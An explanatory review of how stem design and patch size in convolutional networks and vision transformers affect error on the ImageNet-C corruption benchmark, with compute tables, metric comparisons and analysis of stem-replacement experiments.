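# Patch size and stem design as factors in image corruption error

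## Stems, patch size and the measurement of corruption error

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and outputs a label, such as "toucan" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute new numbers from the numbers below. The first layer or layers form the stem, which turns the pixels into a smaller grid of features. Each feature is a list of numbers that describes one region of the image. The layers after the stem have access to the image only through these features.

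There are two main kinds of stem. Convolutional networks, the standard design since AlexNet in 2012, slide small filters across the image in steps shorter than the filter's width, so neighbouring filter positions overlap. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in late 2020, divides the image into non-overlapping square patches and feeds each into the network separately. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, uses non-overlapping patches in its stem and convolutions everywhere else.

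Both kinds of network reach similar accuracy on clean photographs. Noise, blur, fog and heavy compression lower that accuracy, more in some networks than in others. The stem is an obvious candidate for the cause, since it is the only part that processes the damaged pixels directly. Researchers tested this idea mostly between 2021 and 2023, by swapping stems or changing the patch size and scoring the networks on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted images. Their results are easy to misread because a new stem usually also changes the amount of computation or the clean accuracy, and because papers score ImageNet-C on different scales.

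### How an image enters the network

The usual input is a 224×224 image with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. A convolution moves a square window, the kernel, over this grid and computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the window at each position. The stride is the distance in pixels between positions. For an input n pixels wide, a kernel of width k, a stride s and a border of q zeros on each side, the output is ⌊(n + 2q − k)/s⌋ + 1 positions wide, where the brackets mean rounding down. Neighbouring windows share pixels if the kernel is wider than the stride, and tile the image if the two are equal.

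ResNet, the most common convolutional baseline, begins with a 7×7 convolution at stride 2. For a 224×224 image with a border of three zeros, this gives ⌊223/2⌋ + 1 = 112 positions per side. A max-pooling layer then takes the largest value in each 3×3 window, also at stride 2, which reduces the grid to 56×56. Each cell of this grid depends on an 11×11 block of pixels. The blocks start 4 pixels apart, so horizontally adjacent cells share 7 of their 11 pixel columns.

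The patchify stem is a single convolution whose kernel size and stride both equal p. It is equivalent to cutting the image into patches, flattening them and multiplying by a matrix, which is how ViT's stem is often described. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) writes it as an ordinary convolution with kernel size p and stride p. At p = 4 the output is 56×56, the same grid as ResNet's, but each cell depends on 4×4×3 = 48 numbers that no other cell uses. ConvNeXt has this stem. *Repeating versus Nonrepeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2025), which applies ConvNeXt to astronomical radio signals, describes it as less aggressive than the 14×14 or 16×16 convolutions of vision transformers. At p = 16, the usual ViT setting, the output is 14×14 and each cell summarises 16×16×3 = 768 numbers.

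A convolutional stem reaches the same 14×14 grid in stages. Four 3×3 convolutions at stride 2 reduce the width from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14. Each final output depends on a block of the image 31 pixels wide, and neighbouring blocks start 16 pixels apart. *Augmenting Convolutional networks with attention-based aggregation* (2021) uses this stack, with a smooth non-linear function after the convolutions. Other stems combine convolutions with a patchify layer. The code in *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) starts with a 7×7 convolution at stride 2, adds two 3×3 convolutions at 112×112, and then applies a patchify layer with an 8×8 kernel. Although the patchify layer tiles its own input without overlap, its windows on the original image are 29 pixels wide and overlap.

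The smallest departure from the patchify stem is the overlapping patch embedding. Tian, Wu and colleagues define it in *The Role of ViT Design and Training in Robustness To Common Corruptions* as one convolution with a kernel of width p + 2k, a stride of p and zero padding at the border, where k is the number of extra pixels on each side of the patch. With p = 16 and k = 4, the kernel is 24×24, and the output for a 224×224 image is still 14×14, since (224 + 8 − 24)/16 + 1 = 14. The overlap only slightly increases the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) needed to process one image, from 4.61 to 4.68 billion in DeiT-S, a small ViT whose training needs only ImageNet.

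| Stem | Layers | Output grid | Window width (pixels) | Distance between windows | Shared with next window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7×7 stride 2, then 3×3 max pool stride 2 | 56×56 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Patchify, p = 4 | 4×4 stride 4 | 56×56 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patchify, p = 16 | 16×16 stride 16 | 14×14 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Convolutional | four 3×3 stride 2, then 1×1 | 14×14 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Overlapping patch embedding, p = 16, k = 4 | 24×24 stride 16 | 14×14 | 24 | 16 | 8 |

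Replacing the ResNet stem with a 16-pixel patchify stem therefore removes the overlap and makes the grid four times coarser on each side. An experiment that makes only this swap cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The 4-pixel patchify stem is a useful control because it removes the overlap without changing the grid.

### Patch size, tokens and compute

A transformer represents each patch as a feature vector called a token. With p×p patches, a 224×224 image yields (224/p)² tokens, or 49 at p = 32, 196 at p = 16 and 784 at p = 8. The number after the slash in a model name is the patch size, so ViT-B/16 is the base-sized ViT with 16×16 patches.

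Halving the patch size p quadruples the number of tokens, so the layers that process each token separately need four times as much compute. Self-attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, compares every token with every other, so it needs sixteen times as much. The increase in total compute lies between these two figures. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for patches as small as a single pixel. They timed DeiT-Base, a larger version of DeiT-S, and Adventurer-Base, which replaces self-attention with Mamba, a module whose compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

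| Patch size | Tokens | ViT memory per image | DeiT-Base, GPU-hours per epoch | Adventurer-Base, GPU-hours per epoch | Adventurer-Base, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 62 MB | 0.36 | 0.45 | 82.6% |
| 8 | 784 | 252 MB | 1.86 | 1.76 | 83.9% |
| 4 | 3,136 | 1,024 MB | 9.79 | 6.86 | 84.3% |
| 2 | 12,544 | 4,057 MB | 80.06 | 27.45 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 50,176 | 16,118 MB | 967.99 | 115.08 | 84.6% |

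For DeiT-Base, going from p = 16 to p = 8 makes an epoch (one pass through the training images) take about 5 times as long. This is close to the fourfold minimum because attention still accounts for little of the time at a few hundred tokens. Going from p = 2 to p = 1 makes an epoch take 12 times as long. Adventurer's time rises 256-fold across the whole range, the same factor as its token count.

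Clean accuracy keeps improving as patch size decreases, with most of the gain coming from the first reduction. DeiT-Base improves from 81.8% at p = 16 to 83.5% at p = 8. The 84.6% accuracy at 50,176 tokens was measured with Adventurer. Wang, Yu and colleagues limited their ViT runs to 4,096 tokens, so they reached single-pixel patches only on 64×64 images.

They attribute the gain from smaller patches to information that large patches discard. To test whether longer sequences help by themselves, they kept 16×16 patches on 128×128 images and interpolated DeiT-Base's 64 tokens to 256, which adds tokens without adding content. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points, compared with 2.9 when they reached 256 tokens through smaller patches, which rules out sequence length alone as the explanation. But large patches may not discard the information, at least in a base-sized ViT. Its stem maps the 768 numbers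 of a 16×16 patch to a vector of 768 numbers, so it doesn't have to lose any. The fine detail could survive in the token and still be hard for later layers to use.

Raising the resolution increases the token count, as does shrinking the patches. A 448×448 image in 16×16 patches gives 784 tokens, the same as a 224×224 image in 8×8 patches. The larger input did 0.4 points better on clean images at similar FLOPs.

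All of these accuracies are for clean images, but they have a large indirect bearing on corruption error. ViT-B/16 processes 196 tokens to ViT-B/32's 49, uses about four times the compute, and usually differs in clean accuracy as well. Any gap between the two models on corrupted images includes the effects of all these differences.

### A convolutional stem at equal compute

The best-known controlled comparison of stems in vision transformers (ViTs), *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021), holds compute fixed. It was motivated by the difficulty of training ViTs, which needed one particular optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), long schedules and careful settings, while convolutional networks trained well under almost any setup. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the patchify stem was the cause, since a 16×16 kernel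 at stride 16 goes against normal practice for convolutions.

The convolutional stem replaces the patchify stem with a short stack of 3×3 convolutions, four in the smaller models and six in the larger ones, followed by a 1×1 convolution that matches the width of the transformer. In the model of about 4 billion FLOPs, the four layers have 48, 96, 192 and 384 channels. This stem uses 435 million FLOPs, against 58 million for the patchify stem. The difference is roughly the compute of one transformer block, so the models with the convolutional stem have one block fewer. The two versions of the 18-billion-FLOP model are therefore closely matched. The one with the patchify stem uses 17.5 billion FLOPs and takes 11.5 minutes per epoch, while the one with the convolutional stem uses 17.7 billion and takes 11.4 minutes.

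Training became much easier. Xiao and colleagues measured this in several ways:

- Speed of convergence. After 50 epochs, the smallest patchify model was 10 points of error away from its own 400-epoch result. With the convolutional stem the distance was about 6.
- Choice of optimiser. Patchify models lost up to 10 points when the authors trained them with SGD, the standard optimiser for convolutional networks, in place of AdamW. For the larger convolutional-stem models on long schedules the loss was under 0.2 points.
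- Sensitivity to settings. The authors drew 64 random pairs of learning rate and weight decay for each model. Under SGD, about 60% of the runs of the 18-billion-FLOP model with the convolutional stem came within 4 points of the best run. Fewer than 20% did with the patchify stem, and most of those patchify runs failed to converge at all.

Accuracy on clean images also improved. The table gives top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong) after 400 epochs on ImageNet.

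| Model size (FLOPs) | Patchify stem | Convolutional stem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27.7% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| 4 billion | 19.6% | 18.6% | 1.0 |
| 18 billion | 17.9% | 17.0% | 0.9 |
| 36 billion | 18.2% | 16.8% | 1.4 |

The advantage of convolutions held after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. In the 18-billion-FLOP model, error was 16.4% with patches and 15.1% with convolutions.

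An appendix gives partial evidence about which property of the stem is responsible. Adding normalisation and a non-linear function to the patchify stem, both of which the convolutional stem also has, barely changed the error (23.3% against 23.2% at 100 epochs). The appendix also describes hybrids with similar total FLOPs, in which a few 3×3 convolutions precede a patchify layer of varying size. In 50-epoch runs, error was 24.0% for the pure convolutional stem, 24.3% with a 4×4 patchify layer at the end, 25.1% with 8×8, 26.2% with 16×16, and 27.7% for the plain patchify stem. The 16×16 hybrid has overlapping windows on the image, since three 3×3 convolutions come first, but it recovers only about 40% of the gap. Gradual downsampling seems to matter more for clean accuracy than overlap does.

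Xiao and colleagues tested on the ImageNet validation set and on ImageNet-V2, a second test set of new photographs that other researchers collected by following the original procedure, with no noise or blur added. Results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99. The paper recommends the convolutional stem as "a more robust architectural choice", but it means robust to training settings. It did not measure corruption error, so citing it as evidence about image corruption is a mistake. It does suggest a caution for corruption studies, because a stem that lowers clean error by one to three points will probably lower corruption error too, without any special resistance to corruption.

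### ImageNet-C

The benchmark behind nearly all the evidence comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and altered them by algorithm in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity, for 75 corrupted versions of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper speckle.
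- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The corruptions range from barely visible to severe enough to make an image nearly unrecognisable. Researchers are asked not to train on them, because the test is meant to measure how well a network performs on corruptions absent from its training. They can tune on four extra types, one from each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

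Two details of the image files matter for work on stems. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even images meant to show only noise have slight compression damage. The images are also stored at 224×224, as Tian and colleagues point out, so a network with that input size receives the corrupted pixels without any resizing that would smooth them.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a simple average would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet. Write E with subscripts s and c for a network's top-1 error at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error for one type, and the mean over all 15, are

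$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c .$$

Authors multiply the normalised mCE by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction. Lower scores are better. The original ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Its largest improvement over AlexNet is on brightness, where it scores 57, and its smallest is on glass blur, where it scores 89. The score is relative to AlexNet's error, not a percentage of images, so it can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a very small network, scores 104.4.

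Hendrycks and Dietterich recognised that the score rewards clean accuracy, so they added a relative version. It subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing, and so measures how much the network's error rises under corruption. On that version ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. They took this to mean that better accuracy explained most of the progress in corruption robustness up to that time. Architecture still had some effect, since DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower normalised mCE, 73.4. Later researchers often account for clean accuracy by measuring effective robustness, the accuracy under corruption above what a network's clean accuracy predicts.

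### Three scales for the same benchmark

*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) lists DeiT-S at 54.6 on ImageNet-C, while *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists the same model at 42.8. Both tables label the column "IN-C" with a downward arrow and give DeiT-S a clean accuracy of about 80%, but they use different metrics. The first number is normalised mCE, and the second is plain corruption error, which is the average top-1 error without division by AlexNet's error. Tian and colleagues report a normalised mCE of 54.60 and an ImageNet-C accuracy of 57.20% for the model, which corresponds to an error of 42.80%.

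Comparing figures across the two scales can produce a spurious result. ResNet-50 has an error of 76.7 in the table of Mao and colleagues and 51.2 in that of Wang, Bai and colleagues, an apparent improvement of 25 points. Most of this comes from the change of scale, since 51.2 on the plain scale is about 65 on the normalised one, using the DeiT-S ratio as a rough conversion. The remaining 11 points or so are a real improvement, and they go with a better-trained ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy is 78.4%, compared with 76.1% for the older one.

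Conversion between the two scales is only approximate, because they weight the corruptions differently. Suppose AlexNet gets 90% of images wrong under one corruption and 60% under another. A network that cuts its own error by 9 points lowers its CE by 10 points on the first and 15 on the second. The same improvement therefore lowers normalised mCE more when it comes on a corruption where AlexNet made fewer errors, and two networks with the same score on one scale can have different scores on the other. This matters for stems if, as is plausible, a stem helps with only some corruptions. Small discrepancies also arise within the normalised scale. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which sets out both formulas, notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it takes its AlexNet figures from another paper.

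*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021), an important source on patch size, uses a third way of scoring. It reports accuracy averaged over 19 corruption types, the standard 15 plus the four spare ones. The main text describes the usual 75 corruptions, but the appendix gives the figure as 95. The paper's ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet alone, has 52.22% accuracy. Subtracting from 100 gives an error of 47.78%, but this is not comparable with the 42.8 of DeiT-S because it is averaged over a different set of corruptions.

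Bhojanapalli and colleagues also resize most inputs to 384×384. Enlarging an ImageNet-C image stored at 224×224 interpolates between corrupted pixels before they reach the stem. It also changes the effective patch size, since a patch 16 pixels wide in the enlarged image covers about 9.3 pixels of the stored one, and the network receives 576 tokens instead of 196. Comparisons within their table are sound if the models share an input size, but comparisons with papers that use 224×224 inputs are doubtful even after accounting for differences in scale.

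| Measure | Types averaged | Better is | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mCE | 15 | lower | 54.6 |
| Plain corruption error | 15 | lower | 42.8% |
| Accuracy as Bhojanapalli and colleagues average it | 19 | higher | not in their study |
| Retention rate | 15 | higher | 71.65% |

The last row gives the retention rate, ImageNet-C accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) proposed to allow for differences in clean accuracy. For DeiT-S it is 57.20/79.83, or 71.65%. The ResNet-50 of Wang, Bai and colleagues, with 48.8% accuracy under corruption and 78.4% without, retains about 62%. The two networks differ by little more than a point on clean images, so here the ratio reflects a real gap in accuracy under corruption. In other cases it can make a weak model look robust. A network with 70% clean accuracy and 52.5% under corruption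 would retain 75%, more than DeiT-S, despite being less accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

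## Stem replacement experiments in convolutional networks

DeiT-S gets 42.8% of ImageNet-C images wrong on the plain scale, and a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe gets 51.2% wrong. The two networks have different stems, but they also differ in nearly everything above the stem. One can test what the stem contributes by giving a convolutional network the transformer's stem and changing as little else as possible. Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on ImageNet-C in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, a 2022 paper they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023.

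Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, two of the paper's authors, had argued in 2021 that transformers owe their robustness to self-attention. The later paper disputes this by moving three features of transformers into ResNets without adding attention: the patchify stem, larger kernels, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The stem experiments come first, and most change the stem without the other two features.

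### Four ResNet variants at the compute of DeiT-S

A ResNet has four stages of blocks, and each stage works on a coarser grid with more channels than the one before. The standard block in ResNet-50 narrows the features with a 1×1 convolution, applies a 3×3 convolution, and widens them again with another 1×1 convolution. Wang and colleagues replaced the 3×3 convolution with a depthwise one, which filters each channel separately and needs far fewer operations. They built four variants:

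- ResNet-DW keeps the narrow middle of the standard block.
- ResNet-Inverted-DW has a middle four times as wide as the block's input.
- ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW is the inverted block with the depthwise convolution moved to the start, as in ConvNeXt.
- ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW has the depthwise convolution at the end.

Depthwise convolutions save so much compute that the networks would otherwise have been much smaller than DeiT-S. The baselines therefore have wider stages, with 96, 192, 384 and 768 channels instead of 64, 128, 256 and 512, and an adjusted number of blocks in stage 3. They use 4.5 to 4.8 billion FLOPs, compared with 4.6 billion for DeiT-S.

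All the networks used the 300-epoch DeiT training recipe, with the AdamW optimiser and heavy data augmentation. Sharing a recipe matters because a better one can by itself lower a convolutional network's corruption error. But this recipe comes from a transformer with 16×16 patches, and Xiao and colleagues had found that, at least in transformers, patchify stems are more sensitive to the choice of optimiser and settings than convolutional stems are. The recipe may therefore still suit some stems better than others.

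With their original ResNet stems, the four baselines have a clean accuracy of 79.6% to 80.0%, almost the same as DeiT-S at 79.8%. Their plain corruption error is 47.7% to 50.1%, which is 4.9 to 7.3 points higher than the transformer's. Since compute and training recipe are also the same, the patchify stem would have to account for this gap.

### Results for three patch sizes

The ResNet stem was then replaced with a patchify stem of p = 4, 8 or 16. The table gives plain corruption error, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each network uses between 4.4 and 4.8 billion FLOPs.

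| Variant | ResNet stem | p = 4 | p = 8 | p = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 50.1% (79.7%) | 51.2% (79.6%) | 47.6% (79.9%) | 44.3% (78.5%) |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 47.7% (80.0%) | 48.8% (80.2%) | 45.4% (79.8%) | 42.5% (77.9%) |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 47.9% (79.7%) | 48.9% (80.0%) | 46.3% (79.8%) | 43.9% (77.9%) |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 49.0% (79.6%) | 48.6% (79.8%) | 46.2% (79.6%) | 43.8% (78.0%) |

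Replacing the ResNet stem with a patchify stem at p = 4 raises corruption error by 1.0 to 1.1 points in three variants and lowers it by 0.4 points in the fourth. The swap removes the overlap without changing the grid, but it also removes a max-pooling layer and reduces compute by 0.1 to 0.2 billion FLOPs. Still, these results give no evidence that non-overlapping patches alone improve robustness.

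Larger patches reduce corruption error. At p = 16, the error falls by 4.0 to 5.8 points from the baseline, which closes more than three quarters of the gap to DeiT-S in every variant. ResNet-Inverted-DW slightly outperforms DeiT-S. Clean accuracy drops by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the result.

The gains at p = 8 are smaller, at 1.6 to 2.8 points, but all four variants stay within 0.2 points of the baseline in clean accuracy and within 0.2 billion FLOPs in compute. This makes the p = 8 results about as close to a matched comparison as this literature offers. Someone choosing a stem for practical use would probably prefer p = 8 to p = 16 unless corrupted images made up a large part of the expected input.

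Wang and colleagues report a single ImageNet-C figure for each network, averaged over all corruptions. A gain of 5 points could come from a modest improvement on every corruption or a large one on noise alone, and these would need different explanations.

### What changes along with the patch size

A 16×16 patchify stem cannot replace the stem of a ResNet without other changes. The ResNet stem reduces the image fourfold in each direction, and the first blocks of stages 2, 3 and 4 each halve the grid again, so a 224×224 image ends as a 7×7 map. With a 16-fold reduction in the stem and the same three halvings, it would end at about 2×2. The experiments kept the final map at 7×7 by setting the stride to 1 in stage 2 for patch size p = 8, and in stages 2 and 3 for p = 16.

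| Stem | Stage 1 grid | Stage 2 grid | Stage 3 grid | Stage 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, or p = 4 | 56×56 | 28×28 | 14×14 | 7×7 |
| p = 8 | 28×28 | 28×28 | 14×14 | 7×7 |
| p = 16 | 14×14 | 14×14 | 14×14 | 7×7 |

So at p = 16 the first two stages run on a much coarser grid than before. They also cost much less, and the authors spent the savings on extra blocks in stage 3. They do not state how many, but a rough estimate is possible. Most of a block's cost lies in its 1×1 convolutions, and is proportional to the number of grid positions times the input channels times the output channels. From one stage to the next, the positions fall by a factor of four while both channel counts double, so in the baseline a block costs about the same in every stage. At p = 16, a stage 1 block has a sixteenth of its former positions and a stage 2 block a quarter. If the variants keep the three and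 four blocks that ResNet-50 has in those stages, the saving is

$$3 \times \tfrac{15}{16} + 4 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \approx 5.8$$

blocks. At p = 8 it is a little over two. The p = 16 networks are therefore probably about six blocks deeper than their baselines, and ResNet-50 itself has only six blocks in the whole of stage 3.

The coarse grid also enlarges the receptive field of the early layers. A 3×3 depthwise convolution in stage 1 covers a region of the image 19 pixels wide with the ResNet stem and 48 pixels wide with 16×16 patches. This may matter a lot, because the paper's second main finding is that larger kernels also lower corruption error.

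The large patches probably force the stem to discard information. A ResNet stem normally has as many output channels as the first stage, which here would be 96. At p = 4, the stem would then map 48 numbers per patch to 96, so it need not lose anything. At p = 16, it would map 768 numbers to 96, an eightfold reduction. The base-sized ViT has no such bottleneck. The loss of detail is a plausible reason for the drop in clean accuracy, and it could help on corrupted images if much of the discarded detail is noise.

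In this experiment, "patch size" therefore refers to several changes made together. The models use the same total compute but distribute it differently across the network. The lower error could come from the patches, the added depth, or running the early stages on a coarse grid, and the main results table alone is not enough to determine which.

### A convolutional stem with the same downsampling

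As a control, reported in the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues gave the same four variants the convolutional stem of Xiao and colleagues, so that stage 1 starts on the same 14×14 grid as with 16×16 patches. These networks need the same changes to the later strides to end at a 7×7 map, and their FLOPs are within 0.1 billion of the patchify versions. If the coarse grid or the extra blocks caused the patchify versions' lower error, the networks with the convolutional stem should have it too.

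| Variant | Convolutional stem: error (clean accuracy) | Patchify, p = 16: error (clean accuracy) | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 48.4% (79.6%) | 44.3% (78.5%) | 4.1 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 46.2% (79.9%) | 42.9% (78.1%) | 3.3 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 48.4% (79.1%) | 43.9% (77.9%) | 4.5 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 49.0% (79.3%) | 43.8% (78.0%) | 5.2 |

The convolutional stem's clean accuracy is 1.1 to 1.8 points higher, in line with what Xiao and colleagues saw in transformers, but its plain corruption error is also 3.3 to 5.2 points higher. Compared with the original ResNet stem, it lowers the error by 1.7 and 1.5 points in the first two variants, makes no difference in ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW, and raises it by 0.5 points in ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW.

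With the p = 4 results, this covers each kind of stem on a fine and a coarse grid. The next table shows the plain corruption error averaged over the four variants, again with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Grid entering stage 1 | Overlapping convolutions | Patchify stem |
|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 48.7% (79.8%) | 49.4% (79.9%) |
| 14×14 | 48.0% (79.5%) | 43.7% (78.1%) |

Coarsening the grid while keeping overlapping convolutions gains 0.7 points, while switching to patches on the fine grid loses 0.7 points. Making both changes gains 5.0 points. The larger gain therefore requires large patches, and the summary "patchify stems are more robust" omits patch size.

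It is harder to say which property of the large patchify stem matters. On the 14×14 grid, the two stems differ in window overlap, the number of layers, the non-linear functions between those layers, and window width (31 pixels against 16). With the channel widths that Xiao and colleagues used, the convolutional stem also takes about 0.4 billion more FLOPs than the patchify stem, which at equal total compute means one or two fewer blocks in stage 3. That difference seems unlikely to account for 4 points of error, since adding about six blocks and using the coarse grid together have so little effect. An overlapping patch embedding, with one wide kernel at stride 16, would separate the effect of overlap from that of the number of layers, but Wang and colleagues did not try one in these networks.

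They conclude that convolutional stems add little to robustness, which holds for ImageNet-C but not for Stylized-ImageNet, where each image's texture conflicts with the object's shape. In their own table, accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet is 10.6% to 12.9% with the original stem, 16.2% to 16.9% with the convolutional stem, and 16.2% to 17.4% with 16×16 patches. The convolutional stem achieves almost the whole gain without patches, so the coarse grid or the added depth must produce it. A network can evidently become less dependent on texture without becoming much better at handling corruption, which is a reason to distrust arguments that treat the two as one property.

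### Variation between training runs

Most of these figures, including those for the baselines and the networks with only a new stem, come from a single training run. Wang and colleagues repeated training only for the networks that combine all three design changes, using three random seeds for each. The standard deviation of the plain corruption error was 0.6 points for ResNet-DW, 0.4 for ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW and 0.2 for the other two.

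The paper reports two sets of results for ResNet-Inverted-DW with 16×16 patches. The main table has a plain corruption error of 42.5% and a clean accuracy of 77.9%, while the appendix has 42.9% and 78.1%. The figures for the other three variants agree exactly, so the authors presumably trained this network twice, and the difference gives a second, unintended estimate of the variation between training runs. The text also reports a best gain of 6.6 points on Stylized-ImageNet, which matches the appendix, but the largest gain in the main table is 6.4.

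If single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The increases at p = 16 are six to ten times that size and appear in four different networks, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The increases at p = 8 also look real when taken together. The increases of about one point at p = 4 are less certain individually, although three of them are nearly identical. 4×4 patches therefore probably do slight harm or make no difference.

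The stem was tested by itself at only one model size. The larger networks, which were the size of DeiT-B (about 17 billion FLOPs), were trained only with the full combination.

### Whether the gain adds to other changes

The paper's two other changes also lower corruption error. Wang and colleagues write that the three work better together, but this is only partly true for the stem. The table shows how many points the 16×16 patchify stem takes off plain corruption error in three kinds of network: the baseline, one with fewer activation and normalisation layers, and one with both fewer of these layers and larger kernels. The larger kernels are 11×11, except in ResNet-Inverted-DW, which uses 7×7 because training became unstable.

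| Variant | From the baseline | With fewer activation and normalisation layers | With fewer such layers and larger kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 5.2 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

Removing normalisation and activation layers hardly affects the stem's contribution. The 5.3 for ResNet-Inverted-DW may be wrong, however, because two rows in the source table for fewer layers are identical across two variants in every column, apparently by mistake. With 11×11 kernels, the stem's contribution falls to half or less, and the variant with 7×7 kernels retains the most.

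The overlap also shows in the effect of larger kernels. In networks that already have fewer normalisation and activation layers, larger kernels lower the error by an average of 2.3 points with the ResNet stem. With the 16×16 patchify stem, they have no effect on average, changing the error by −0.7, +0.4, −0.6 and +0.9 points in the four variants. In two of these variants, combining all the changes gives a higher error than combining the patchify stem with just one other change.

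Large patches and large kernels thus seem to be partial substitutes. Both widen the region of the image that an early layer covers. This can't fully explain the patchify stem's effect, though, because the convolutional stem gains little even though a 3×3 kernel behind it covers a wider region (63 pixels, against 48 behind the patchify stem).

### The stem steps in ConvNeXt and ConvMixer

ConvNeXt is often cited as an example of a robust convolutional network with a patchify stem. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built it by changing a ResNet one step at a time and measuring accuracy after each step, so the effect of the stem is easy to see. In the ResNet-50-sized network, switching to a 4×4 patchify stem changed clean accuracy from 79.36% to 79.51% and reduced computation from 4.53 to 4.42 billion FLOPs. The accuracies are means over three seeds, and the standard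 deviation after the switch was 0.18 points, larger than the 0.15-point change. In a network of about 14 billion FLOPs, accuracy went from 81.33% to 81.59%.

Liu and colleagues concluded that a simple patchify layer can replace the ResNet stem with similar performance. Results from Wang and colleagues' p = 4 networks are consistent with this, as clean accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.3 points.

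The ConvNeXt paper reports normalised mCE on ImageNet-C only for finished models, including ConvNeXt-T (53.2) and the original ResNet-50 (76.7), and not for the intermediate steps. These results are not evidence that the stem accounts for any of the 23.5-point difference. Nearly half of it probably comes from the modern training recipe, judging by Wang and colleagues' better-trained ResNet-50, and the rest from a dozen changes to the architecture. The one direct test of a 4×4 stem on corrupted images, also by Wang and colleagues, found no benefit in three of four variants.

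ConvNeXt-T also shows that a convolutional network can do well on ImageNet-C without large patches. Wang and colleagues measured its plain corruption error at 41.6%. Their own networks, which combine 16×16 patches with larger kernels and fewer normalisation and activation layers, score between 40.9% and 42.3% at similar compute, but their clean accuracy is 2 to 3 points lower. ConvNeXt-T shares the other two features that worked in those networks, with 7×7 kernels and few normalisation and activation layers.

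ConvMixer, the network in *Patches Are All You Need?*, keeps the same grid from the stem to the last layer, so changing the patch size doesn't require removing later strides or rearranging stages. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter trained otherwise identical 20-block models at two patch sizes, and clean accuracy was 81.37% at p = 7 and 78.92% at p = 14. The model with larger patches used less compute and processed images about four times as fast. With better training settings, a 24-block model reached 80.21% at p = 14, but the 20-block model at p = 7 reached 82.20% with the same settings.

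The loss of 2.45 points at equal depth is larger than the 1.2 to 2.1 points that Wang and colleagues lost at p = 16. They used the saved compute to add blocks, which may have recovered part of the loss. The loss from large patches also varies between designs. Trockman and Kolter list a constant-grid version of MobileNetV3 that scores 80.6% at p = 8 and 77.6% at p = 16, while ResMLP-B24, which has no convolutions in its blocks, scores 81.0% at both sizes.

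A wider range of patch sizes was practical to test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes. A small ConvMixer with 9×9 kernels had a clean accuracy of 95.88% at patch size p = 1, 95.00% at p = 2, 92.61% at p = 4 and 85.57% at p = 8. Here too, the effect of patch size depended on kernel size. With 3×3 kernels, 2×2 patches did better than single pixels (94.08% against 93.61%). With 5×5 kernels the two were nearly equal, and from 7×7 upwards single pixels did better. This resembles the substitution between patches and kernels in the ImageNet-C results, though the CIFAR-10 figures are clean accuracies on much smaller images.

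### Later work

A brief search found no replication of the ImageNet-C stem comparison from 2025 or 2026. Several later papers cover neighbouring ground.

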